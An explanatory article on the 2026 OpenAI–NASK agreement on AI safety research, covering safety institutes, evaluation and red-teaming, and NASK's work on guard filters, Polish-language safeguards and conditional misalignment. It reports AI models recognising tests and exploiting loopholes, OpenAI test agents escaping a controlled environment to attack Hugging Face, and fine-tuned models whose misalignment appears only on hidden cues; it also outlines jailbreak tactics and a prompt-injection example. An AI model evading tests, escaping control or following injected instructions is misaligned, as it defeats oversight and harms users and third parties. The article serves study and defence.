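# The AI safety research agreement between OpenAI and Poland's NASK

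## Background: NASK, OpenAI and public testing of AI

On 23 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that it had signed an agreement with NASK, a Polish state research institute. OpenAI said the two would "explore collaboration on AI safety, security and technical research".

### The two parties

NASK stands for Naukowa i Akademicka Sieć Komputerowa, the Research and Academic Computer Network. The chairman of Poland's Committee for Scientific Research created it in December 1993, in the early years of the Polish internet, and NASK's *Shaping a Digital Future* still claims, "We took Poland online." In 2017 the government made it a state research institute, which under Polish law is legally and financially separate from the ministries and outside the public finance sector, but supervised by a minister. The minister for digital affairs supervises NASK and approves its statute and accounts.

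The current statute, printed in Minister Cyfryzacji's *Decyzja nr 1 Ministra Cyfryzacji* (2025), gives NASK a very wide range of tasks. NASK's research fields include cryptology, biometrics, machine learning and quantum communication. It also certifies the security of IT products, carries out security tests, works on the national network for schools and helps build the software Polish offices use to manage documents.

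A government audit, *Wystąpienie pokontrolne* (Cieszyński, 2023), put NASK's 2022 revenue at 600.8 million złoty (roughly €130 million), of which 68% came from grants. Most of the grant money in those years came from the digital affairs minister. NASK expected to employ 1,192 people by the end of 2023, about two thirds more than in 2020. Only 18 of its staff counted as scientists. The auditors considered that few for a research institute, though they also noted that NASK held one of the highest state grades for its work in computing and telecommunications. The figures show that NASK is a large provider of digital services to the state with a small research core, but they predate its AI centre and don't show how many people study AI there now.

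NASK runs CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks on Polish networks, which has had access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models since July 2026. In December 2024, NASK formed the AI Safety Research Center out of its AI division to study the risks of AI. *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the center serves as Poland's AI safety institute.

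OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT and one of a few developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. It had Polish connections before the agreement. Notes from Poland's *OpenAI to acquire Polish-founded startup* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune.ai, whose tools help developers follow the training of their models.

### What an AI safety institute is

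An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first one on 26 October 2023, and it opened a week later, on the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It had previously been the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months hiring people who could assess such systems. The United States and Singapore set up national bodies with similar aims at about the same time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

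The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two main reasons for a government to test AI. The companies that built the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only a state can handle. The government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, referred more bluntly to companies "marking their own homework".

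The new institute was to run tests, do basic research on AI safety and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The tests were to examine whether a model helps people who want to do harm, how it affects society, how well its protections hold up, and whether it has abilities that could let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The British institute could not keep a model off the market, as a medicines regulator can with a drug. The UK government wrote that the institute would neither declare any system "safe" nor take responsibility for decisions to release one. Developers were to give it information voluntarily. An institute of this kind therefore needs a developer's consent to see a model before the public does, which is why institutes and companies sign agreements. A company that dislikes the questions can stop answering them,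 but it may also have less to fear from showing unfinished work to a body that cannot fine it. How far this makes up for the institute's lack of power depends on what each agreement lets the testers see and publish.

Several of these bodies have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, and OpenAI calls its American partner the Center for Advancing Standards and Innovation for Super Intelligence.

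Governments agreed to form a network of the institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and founded it that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a new focus on the science of testing. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Poland is not a separate member and takes part, at most, through the EU.

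The network's main product so far is advice on method. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul again and completed a first guide to good practice for outside testers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, much of which deals with mundane problems that determine results. Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because one allowed it more computing time per answer, so testers need to record and match such settings. They also need to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. Otherwise they may report that a model lacks an ability because they asked it badly.

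Members added papers on questions the guide leaves open. The Canadian institute argued that testers should publish as much as possible about their methods but hold back details that would help an attacker, such as tricks that got past a model's protections. The French institute advised testers with little time or money to ask first what decision a test is meant to inform and which results would change it. For a centre inside an institute like NASK, that may be the most useful advice in these papers. The network's next subject is AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

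### Evaluation, red-teaming and safeguards

One example can illustrate three terms that come up constantly in this field. Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. To test a model's knowledge of biology, testers might write a few hundred questions about laboratory problems, have biologists determine the correct answers, and score the model's answers against theirs. If the model does about as well as the biologists, it has the relevant knowledge, and the developer has to consider who can obtain that knowledge from it.

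So the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm from an AI system. It can train the model to refuse such requests. It can add a filter, a second program that reads questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can also monitor use and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. The red team knows that the model refuses a direct request for harmful material, so it claims to work on vaccines, asks for a scene in a novel, splits the request into pieces that each look harmless, or switches to a language in which the developer has tested less. If one of these works, the team has found a vulnerability. The developer repairs the safeguard, and the team starts again.

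*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models did give such help. Much AI testing ends with this kind of uncertainty.

Part of the reason is that it is easier to observe whether a model refuses than whether its answer is dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as the model produces something harmful. Nobody then finds out whether a real person could have used the answer, or how far the same person would have got with an ordinary web search. To learn that, testers have to compare people who have the model with people who have only the usual resources. The difference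 between the two groups, which researchers call uplift, is what the developer in the example wanted to know, but it is much slower and more expensive to measure than a score on a list of questions.

A test with no failures is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Suppose testers want to distinguish a model that never gives dangerous help from one that gives it in 1 conversation out of 100. They ask 300 independent questions and see no failure. The worse model would pass this test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result is about twenty times as likely with the good model, which is decent evidence. Now suppose the worse model fails only once in 10,000 conversations, which would still mean many failures across a hundred million users. It would pass the same test 97% of the time, so the testers would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

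Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives this boundary in general form. For harms above a certain rate, a test of modest size is good evidence of safety, and a test with no failures can even outweigh a single reproduced failure. For rarer harms, no fixed list of questions of practical length is enough. The boundary falls in proportion to the number of trials, so a failure ten times as rare takes about ten times as many questions to test for. Red teams can do better than a fixed list because they search for failures, but Kaur argues that an attack is useful evidence only if it works more often on unsafe models than on safe ones.

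All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise more often when they are being tested, and that they also exploit loopholes in the tests. Either behaviour can hide a dangerous ability until after release.

### Safety, security and one Polish word

The agreement mentions both safety and security. AI safety concerns harm from a system's own behaviour or from people who misuse it. AI security concerns protecting the system from attackers, such as thieves who want to copy the model or intruders who tamper with its training data. If the model in the example gives a dangerous recipe to someone who simply asks, that is a safety problem. If someone steals the model and removes its refusals, the problem began with a security failure.

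In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) instead propose separating the two by intention, with safety dealing with accidents and security with adversaries. They use the example of sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, will reveal that noise on the line has garbled something. But an adversary can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a secret key to protect against that. On this view, tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code is a security matter, whereas Bengio and colleagues count malicious use among the risks that a report on AI safety should cover.

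There is a good argument for the narrower definition, since accidents and enemies require different tools, but the two overlap in practice, as Lin and colleagues themselves point out. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its test agents had escaped a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security breach for Hugging Face. The British institute's remit included both safety and security from the start.

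The Polish word *bezpieczeństwo* means both safety and security. NASK's statute uses it for the security of the state and for children's safe use of computer networks. The headline of Stasiuk's (2026) article about the agreement in the newspaper Puls Biznesu, *OpenAI i NASK łączą siły. Wspólnie będą badać bezpieczeństwo AI*, uses only this word where OpenAI's English title has "safety and security".

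The AI centre's Polish name, Ośrodek Badań nad Bezpieczeństwem Sztucznej Inteligencji, contains the same word, which translators have rendered as both "security" and "safety". The centre is the "AI Security Research Center" in NASK's workshop slides, *AI Security Standards* (2025), and the "AI Security Research Centre" in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Security Research Centre at the Research and Academic Computer Network* (2025), which describes its work as AI research with an emphasis on cybersecurity. Poland's agency for academic exchange has called it the "Center for Research on Artificial Intelligence Security". It is the "AI Safety Research Center" in NASK's *Driving Innovation Through Research*, where the line underneath is a promise to tackle "the security challenges posed by AI", and in Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland’s NASK collaborate on AI safety research* (2026).

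## What OpenAI and NASK agreed in October 2026

The agreement is weaker than most of the headlines about it. In the first sentence of its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that the parties had agreed "to explore collaboration". The announcement's title is firmer: the two "partner to advance AI safety and security". The press mostly followed the title. Stanciuc called the agreement a "research deal" and wrote that the organisations would work together to test AI systems. Stasiuk's Polish headline translates as "OpenAI and NASK join forces. Together they will study AI safety."

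Reuters stayed closer to the original, reporting that the two sides "will explore ways to" evaluate AI systems as these grow more capable, find vulnerabilities in them and strengthen safeguards. EconoTimes' *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026) also kept the cautious verb "explore". The wording matters because an institute needs access to a model to test it, but can fulfil an agreement to explore ways of testing models with a workshop and a paper.

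Stasiuk writes that OpenAI signed a *porozumienie*, then calls the same document an *umowa* when he describes what will happen under it. An *umowa* is a contract. Polish public bodies often use *porozumienie*, which means an understanding, when they declare that they intend to cooperate. The English word "agreement" covers both, so an outsider can't tell whether the document binds either party, though the word "explore" suggests that it doesn't.

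Telecompaper's *OpenAI to work with Poland's NASK on AI safety* gives a third version of the partnership's aims, which differs enough from OpenAI's wording that it may come from a NASK statement. In this version, the partnership is meant to identify the risks of AI "more rapidly", improve defences against them, and allow a better assessment of how AI can help the security and resilience of digital services. "Digital services" is a little more concrete than OpenAI's "digital ecosystem", and it suits an institute that runs such services for the Polish state. This version is no more specific about who will do what.

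### The three tasks and the further aim

In the announcement, "evaluate" could involve very different levels of access. At most, NASK's centre would receive a new OpenAI model weeks before the public, with its filters switched off, and tell OpenAI what the model can do. At the least, researchers from the two organisations would compare test methods, and NASK would then try those methods on ChatGPT like any other customer. The "increasingly capable AI systems" need not be OpenAI's. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and NASK can test those without anyone's consent.

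Identifying vulnerabilities can also mean finding flaws in either AI systems or ordinary software. A flaw in an AI system might let someone hide an instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent send its user's passwords to a stranger. In ordinary software, a programming error might let an intruder take over a router. OpenAI probably means flaws in AI systems, because it cites as a precedent its work with the American and British institutes, which helped to "identify and fix security vulnerabilities in AI agents". NASK's record with OpenAI, however, is in ordinary software, where CERT Polska used the company's models to find six flaws in routers.

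Experience with ordinary software applies only partly to AI models. The maker of a router can usually find and correct the faulty lines of code. A model that follows a hidden instruction has no faulty line to correct, so its developer has to retrain it or add a filter, and a slightly different attack may still work.

Only OpenAI can change the safeguards on its models. NASK can help strengthen them by attacking them, reporting which attacks succeeded and suggesting repairs. The value of this work depends on whether OpenAI acts on the reports, and neither party has announced a deadline or procedure for that. OpenAI has good reasons to fix known weaknesses, but a stricter filter can also block harmless requests and annoy customers, so the company will sometimes have a reason to leave a weakness unfixed.

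The News International's *OpenAI partners with Poland's NASK to strengthen AI safety* (2026) adds two tasks, detecting AI-generated content and dealing with AI's problems in many languages. EconoTimes attributes these subjects to NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, who was describing research the centre already does. That is the likelier reading, since Reuters, Stanciuc and Stasiuk list only the other three tasks. Still, NASK may have most to offer OpenAI on language, since the company already works with British and American testers. A safeguard that works in English can fail in Polish, and people who speak Polish every day are more likely to notice.

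The further aim is a more secure and resilient digital ecosystem, with AI as a tool for defenders. This is the vaguest item in the announcement, but the only one on which the two sides had visibly begun work. Three months before the agreement, and separately from it, CERT Polska gained access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, the company's cyber defence programme.

As part of that programme, OpenAI lists cyber partnerships with Poland, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany and the Netherlands, and with EU bodies such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These partnerships provide trusted access, meaning vetted organisations get a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. The October agreement might extend this work to other parts of NASK or to other models, but neither side has said so.

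### The reasons each side gave

Nielek called the collaboration "a natural step" for NASK and its AI centre. "AI safety cannot be achieved in isolation," he said, and in Stasiuk's Polish version he also called it a joint effort. He expected NASK's research expertise and OpenAI's technical capabilities to help anticipate risks, strengthen safeguards and "build public trust in these transformative technologies".

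Nielek's point about isolation is sound, since an institute without legal powers depends on the developer for anything beyond the finished product. Public trust is a more awkward goal for a tester. If NASK published a serious weakness, trust in the product would fall, and should. Nielek presumably means trust that a product has earned by passing good tests, and the phrase is common in such announcements. But it raises the question of what NASK may do with an unfavourable result.

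Nielek sounded more reserved in July, when CERT Polska got access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Polish technology site CentrumXP quotes him as saying that a human always checks the model's work. He found the tool very useful, but added that this did not mean his people were less effective without it. His loftier tone in October may be because he had only a plan to discuss then, rather than a particular tool.

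Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, praised Poland's "exceptional scientists and technical talent" and said many of these people had helped lead research at OpenAI. According to Stasiuk, he also said Polish scientists and specialists could help test solutions and check the assumptions behind their safety.

That last remark is the best reason anyone gave for the agreement. A developer who believes a model is safe relies on assumptions, for example that a filter which catches an open request for malicious code will also catch a disguised one. The people who built the filter are poorly placed to question it because they designed it around the disguises they could think of. Outsiders with different habits and another language will think of others. In July, Duff Gordon had praised Polish cyber specialists for their experience with attackers and called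 them key partners in protecting critical infrastructure. By October he was offering Polish scientists a part in examining OpenAI's own work, which is a more significant offer if the company is sincere.

In the announcement, OpenAI gave a more general reason, writing that as AI systems become more capable, collaboration between developers and public research institutions across borders "will be essential" to understanding the risks. EconoTimes adds that OpenAI presented the agreement as part of its campaign for international technical standards.

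Reuters, Stanciuc and Stasiuk all mentioned the agreement alongside the escape of OpenAI's test agents and their attack on Hugging Face, implying a further motive. After that incident, OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that public bodies examine its work. The research could still be worthwhile, and this interest may even be what persuades OpenAI to let outsiders in. But OpenAI's reputation benefited on the day of the announcement, while any benefit to safety depends on work that the two sides have yet to describe.

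### OpenAI's Polish ties

Facts support Duff Gordon's compliment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is Polish. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, graduated from the University of Warsaw and returned there in 2023 for a debate with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and another Polish colleague, Szymon Sidor. According to The Recursive, which covers start-ups in the region, Altman said during the visit that he did not know what Poland did to produce such engineers and researchers, but he thought their rigour had been "very important to OpenAI's success". The visitors also met the Polish prime minister and discussed how to balance the opportunities of AI against regulation.

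A month after the agreement, Pachocki proposed that the industry voluntarily limit the development of advanced AI until it has stronger methods for safety and monitoring, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI* (2026). The proposal has no evident connection with NASK, but it suggests that Pachocki, OpenAI's most senior scientist, considers present methods inadequate for more advanced AI. The Polish centre is supposed to help find better ones.

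OpenAI's purchase of Neptune.ai is a more commercial tie. Notes from Poland reported that OpenAI had reached a "definitive agreement to acquire" the company, whose founder, Piotr Niedźwiedź, confirmed the sale. OpenAI said it wanted to strengthen the tools and infrastructure behind its frontier research, so the purchase was about building models, not safety. In business, a definitive agreement is the binding contract that follows any preliminary ones. OpenAI evidently uses firm language when it has made a firm commitment, which is one more reason to take "explore" literally.

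OpenAI has also advertised a remote job in Poland to lead its policy work and partnerships in Central and Eastern Europe and the Baltic states, so it probably expects more agreements with governments in the region.

All of this helps explain why OpenAI is well disposed towards Poland, but it is weak evidence about NASK. Pachocki and Zaremba show that Poland can educate excellent researchers, but both work for an American company. NASK has a small research core and has to recruit from the same pool, and few public institutes can match what a frontier AI company pays.

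### What is not public

Neither side has published the text of the agreement. EconoTimes noted the same day that the announcement gave no budget, schedule, first projects or evaluation protocols, and named no models for NASK to assess. The parties have also not disclosed how much access NASK will get or what it may publish, which will probably determine how valuable the work is.

A tester who uses the public version of ChatGPT can't easily distinguish the model's behavior from the effect of its filters. If ChatGPT refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have declined or a filter may have stopped the answer. To find out which happened, the tester needs access to a version without filters. This is important because a model that would have answered is dangerous in the hands of anyone who gets around the filter.

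Seeing the reasoning that many models write out before they answer also helps, because it can reveal that a model has recognised a test. Companies usually show the public only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it. With deeper access, NASK would also have to protect unfiltered models from criminals who would like to steal them.

The date of access also matters. If NASK sees a model only after release, millions of people may already have used a flawed version that OpenAI could have delayed or fitted with a safeguard.

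Suppose NASK finds that a safeguard fails three times as often in Polish as in English. If NASK is free to publish, Polish schools and offices will learn about the problem and OpenAI will have a reason to fix it quickly. An OpenAI veto over publication would mean that the public hears only the findings OpenAI likes and can't infer anything from NASK's silence. A sensible compromise is coordinated disclosure, which security researchers already use for ordinary software. They report a flaw privately to the maker and publish it once a fix is ready. This works best with a deadline, because otherwise a slow fix could delay publication indefinitely.

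Serious tests of AI take computing time as well as staff. If OpenAI provides the computing for free, NASK comes to depend on the company it is examining; otherwise, Polish taxpayers pay for part of OpenAI's quality control. Either arrangement can be defended, but the public can't judge NASK's results without knowing which one the parties chose.

OpenAI and NASK may have innocent reasons for disclosing so little. They have only agreed to explore working together, so they may have no projects to disclose yet. Testers also have good reason to keep some questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. But OpenAI and NASK could disclose who pays and who decides what NASK can publish without revealing any test questions. Because NASK is a state institute, a journalist could request the text of the agreement under Poland's law on access to public information, although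 that law protects trade secrets and OpenAI might well invoke that protection.

### Reaction

Most press coverage appeared on the day of the announcement and repeated it, adding a paragraph or two on runaway agents. EconoTimes came closest to criticism by listing missing details. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor NASK appeared to have announced a first joint project or published a joint result.

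The agreement also seems to have drawn little reaction in Poland. No prominent Polish politician or researcher appears to have attacked it, or to have championed it beyond the two parties' own statements. That is weak evidence of approval, because critics would need to know the terms on access or publication before they could object to them.

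## What NASK's AI Safety Research Center studies

OpenAI and NASK have announced no joint projects, so the best guide to what NASK could contribute is its published research. Much of it is about filters that recognise harmful text, and some of the most interesting results concern OpenAI's own models.

### From AI division to safety institute

NASK turned its AI division into the centre in December 2024. The Polish government's website, gov.pl, presented the change as a response to the growing need for safety and transparency in AI. According to the OECD, the centre is supposed to study the vulnerabilities of AI systems and their malicious use, and to help shape national and international approaches to AI safety. Its director is Szymon Łukasik, according to *Innovation in Polish science*, a page from NAWA, Poland's agency for academic exchange.

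An outsider can't tell which of NASK's units belong to the AI Safety Research Center. Sebastian Cygert heads the Department of AI Safety and Transparency, which runs NASK's main projects on the safety of AI models. Other departments work on language processing and on audiovisual analysis, including deepfakes. NASK's announcements of Cygert's projects mention only his department, and in April 2026 NASK credited the language department's achievements to a "Research and Development Center". It is therefore safer to attribute all their work to NASK as a whole.

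Several of the researchers also work at universities, Cygert at Gdańsk University of Technology and two of his co-authors, Maciej Chrabąszcz and Jan Dubiński, at Warsaw University of Technology. Such joint posts are common in Polish science, and they give NASK access to more people than its own small research staff.

No public law or decree seems to have made the centre Poland's AI safety institute. Stanciuc called it that in October 2026, but the OECD's entry, which an analyst updated in December 2025, lists it as a research centre and a non-binding initiative and mentions no such appointment. The centre may have the title only because no other Polish body does similar work. Poland has no seat of its own in the international network of institutes, so an agreement with OpenAI is worth more to NASK than to an institute that already compares methods with the British and Americans several times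 a year.

### SAFEAI and Eval FM

NASK's *Safe AI* (2026) announced the department's SAFEAI project in March. Part of the project is to develop ways to detect whether a model's training data included private records, copyrighted books or the answers to tests later used to judge the model. Developers often don't disclose this data, so outsiders can't check it directly. A common approach in the field is to compare how well a model predicts a text with how well it predicts similar texts that can't have been in its training data. If it completes the sentences of one novel much better than those of a comparable novel published after the model was trained, the first novel was probably in the training data.

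The project also covers steering and guard models, which are AI models used as filters. Steering alters the chatbot's internal signals as it writes, to push it away from a certain kind of answer. SAFEAI is also meant to produce tests that stay reliable even if older test questions have leaked into training data. NASK plans to release the tools openly. Members of the team take part in two programmes for AI safety researchers, the Astra Fellowship and MARS.

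Cygert also leads Eval FM, a project to test AI models. NASK (2026) announced in August that it had won PLN 1,174,946 (roughly €275,000) from the National Science Centre's SONATA programme, which supports researchers early in their independent careers. The team will examine whether models can cope with new situations or only reproduce memorised training data. They will also look for hidden vulnerabilities, including backdoors, which are behaviours triggered only by particular content in a prompt. The project also aims to make fine-tuning safer. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into the model.

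The grant equals about 0.2% of NASK's 2022 revenue. It can support a small team, but it won't buy much computing time by the standards of a frontier developer. On 22 October 2026, the day before the OpenAI agreement, NASK reported that Cygert had won one of Polityka magazine's science awards.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

One paper with a NASK author shows why Eval FM's search for hidden vulnerabilities is worthwhile. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general, a problem they called emergent misalignment. A model trained on programming answers with security holes, for instance, might praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Others then proposed remedies, such as diluting the bad examples with good ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these remedies remove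 the problem or only hide it.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They asked the model open questions and collected 100 answers to each. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Asking how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry" raised the rate from zero to 4.3%.

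A second experiment mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers told the models to format their answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

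Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, a remedy that Anthropic has used in training its own models. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to carry it over into other situations. The researchers tried this on training examples that had led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a certain format. Inoculation mostly stopped this, but when the researchers gave the model the inoculation instruction again, it called itself Hitler nearly every time. Some of the retrained models also did so often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the original instruction.

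Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial, and no developer would knowingly train a model on poisonous recipes, but it imitates real training data, which contains some bad examples among many good ones. Their results also make it harder to interpret a test that finds no failures. Testers can find a rare failure by asking more questions, but ordinary questions won't reveal one that depends on a cue such as fish, however many they ask. They have to guess the cue, and they can guess much better if the developer tells them what was in the training data.

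Dubiński and colleagues needed no special access for this, because OpenAI sells fine-tuning to ordinary customers. NASK can claim only part of the credit, because Dubiński was the only author from NASK and also listed Warsaw University of Technology and the research organisation Constellation as affiliations.

### A cheap filter that needs inside access

Guard models work fairly well but are expensive because a second large model has to run on every message. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) asked whether the chatbot's own internal signals could do the same job. The paper, with Cygert as last author, appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference.

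When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for many prompts that people had already marked as safe or harmful. For each layer, they calculated an average list for the safe prompts and another for the harmful ones. To judge a new prompt, the filter measures how far its list *h* lies from each average *μ*:

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

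Here Σ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. An unusual value therefore counts for less if that number often differs between prompts. The filter then combines the results from the most informative layers into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

The researchers compared filters on eight sets of prompts by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 100. The NASK filter averaged 90.18 when it used signals from the open model OLMo2, compared with 88.93 for WildGuard, the best of five guard models. With three other chatbots, the NASK filter scored between 85.95 and 88.30, below WildGuard but above the other four guard models.

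The better argument for the method is that it adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to read a prompt and needs only about 1,000 examples to train a competitive version. A public office could therefore adapt it to its own rules without a large budget. When the researchers attached it to the chatbot Mistral and made it refuse every flagged prompt, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 78% to 16%, while the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused rose from about 2% to 6%.

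That second figure could matter more in practice than it does in a test. The researchers report that the filter raises a false alarm on about 1% of purely harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with that error rate will flag about ten harmless prompts for every harmful one. A company might therefore use the filter only to select prompts for a slower, more careful check.

NASK can't try this filter on ChatGPT as an ordinary customer, because the method needs the model's internal signals and customers see only its answers. OpenAI would have to run the method itself or give NASK much deeper access.

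### PLLuM, the Polish language model

NASK has also helped build AI models, so it has first-hand knowledge of some of the problems developers face. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) describes a family of 18 openly available models for Polish. Six institutions, including NASK, developed the models with funding from the digital affairs ministry and released the first ones in early 2025. Wrocław University of Science and Technology led the work. NAWA, which tried PLLuM in a pilot project, writes that NASK leads HIVE, the consortium responsible for developing, testing and distributing the models.

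The developers collected 140 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Polish text. They then trained the models on 77,000 instructions paired with good responses, and on about 100,000 records of which answers people preferred. The last safeguard is a filter that checks each answer with word lists, fixed rules and small AI classifiers. It can block an answer, correct it or make the model try again, and it removes personal data.

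NASK commissioned the project's legal analysis, which concluded that Polish law gave no basis for copying whole copyrighted works to train a public generative model without permission. The open models therefore use only licensed material and texts that copyright doesn't cover, such as laws and official documents, so the developers know a good deal about what is and isn't in the training data. This could make PLLuM useful to SAFEAI, since researchers can properly check a method for detecting training data only if they already know which texts the model was trained on.

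The PLLuM team red-teamed its models and monitored how often they refused harmless requests. This is useful preparation for work with OpenAI, because a tester who has had to keep a product usable is less likely to recommend a safeguard that blocks many harmless requests. But the PLLuM models are much smaller than frontier models, and most of the dangers that worry frontier developers come from abilities that PLLuM doesn't have.

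### Do safeguards weaken in Polish?

Testing safeguards in Polish makes sense in theory because developers train refusals and filters mostly on English examples and rely on the model to apply the same distinctions in other languages. This can fail if the model's training data included little Polish, if the harmful meaning depends on slang, or if a translation has lost the tone of the original. The same Polish word can also appear in many forms, because its ending changes and many people leave out the accents when they type quickly.

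*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first serious Polish test set for guard models. All four authors, including Łukasik, work at NASK. They used AI models to generate questions, collected answers from several chatbots, and had three human reviewers label more than 7,000 of these texts as safe or as one of 14 kinds of harm. On the first 100 texts, which all three reviewed, their agreement was very high (0.92, where 1 is perfect). The final test set has 700 harmful texts and 200 safe ones.

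The researchers then made a garbled version with typing errors, missing accents and similar noise, and machine-translated the clean version into English. They also trained their own filters, the best of which is based on HerBERT, a small Polish language model. The scores below are again F1, but on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over safe and harmful texts. A filter that flags everything would score 0.44.

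| Filter | Polish | Garbled Polish | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as Meta released it | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with definitions of each harm | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4.1, with definitions of each harm | 0.827 | 0.506 | not reported |
| HerBERT, with all the Polish training data | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.638 |

The filter trained on Polish does best in Polish, as the researchers hoped. But Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini also did slightly better in Polish than in English, although Polish isn't among the eight languages that Llama Guard officially supports. Llama Guard may have had an unfair advantage, because the reviewers started from its labels and corrected them. On a different test, which the researchers translated from English into Polish, it scored almost the same in both languages (0.789 in English and 0.784 in Polish). However, nobody checked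 the quality of the translation, and translated English may be easier for such a filter than the Polish that people actually write.

Training Llama Guard on Polish examples raised both its Polish and English scores on this second test to 0.836, so much of the benefit seems to have come from having more examples rather than from their being in Polish.

HerBERT provides the clearest evidence that a filter can fail in another language, though it learned from Polish and did badly in English, and the usual worry is the reverse. HerBERT is small and its developers trained it only on Polish, while large models are trained on many languages and seem much better at applying distinctions learned in one language to another. If that is the explanation, OpenAI has less reason to worry about its main models in Polish than about any small filters used with them. A version of HerBERT trained only on the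 PL-Guard examples also scored 0.927 on NASK's test but 0.678 on the Polish translation of the other test, so a filter can evidently do well on one test set without being equally good at its job.

The most surprising result in the table is GPT-4.1's drop from 0.827 to 0.506 when the Polish was garbled. The reason is unclear, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini was much less affected. The researchers made no garbled English version, so the weakness may have nothing to do with Polish. OpenAI would presumably want to know about it, and running the same test in English would take an afternoon.

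*Bielik Guard* (2026), from a later Polish project, reports that multilingual filters such as Llama Guard 3 have higher false positive rates and lower precision on Polish text, meaning they too often flag harmless messages. The paper presents a competing filter, so its developers had an interest in this result, but it is plausible. The paper also criticises NASK's HerBERT filter for relying partly on translated examples, which may not reflect how Poles write, and for a licence that restricts commercial use.

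These measurements show only how well a filter recognises harmful text, not how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer in Polish that it would have refused in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that attacks may work better in languages with less training data, but whether this is true of OpenAI's current models in Polish remains an open question.

### What the centre can offer OpenAI

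NASK could help answer that question. Its researchers could write the same requests in natural Polish and natural English, send both to an OpenAI model many times, and have Polish speakers judge the answers. NASK already has categories of harm, experienced reviewers and a method for adding realistic typing errors. OpenAI could hire people to do this, but it would have to find them first, and the public would have less reason to trust the result.

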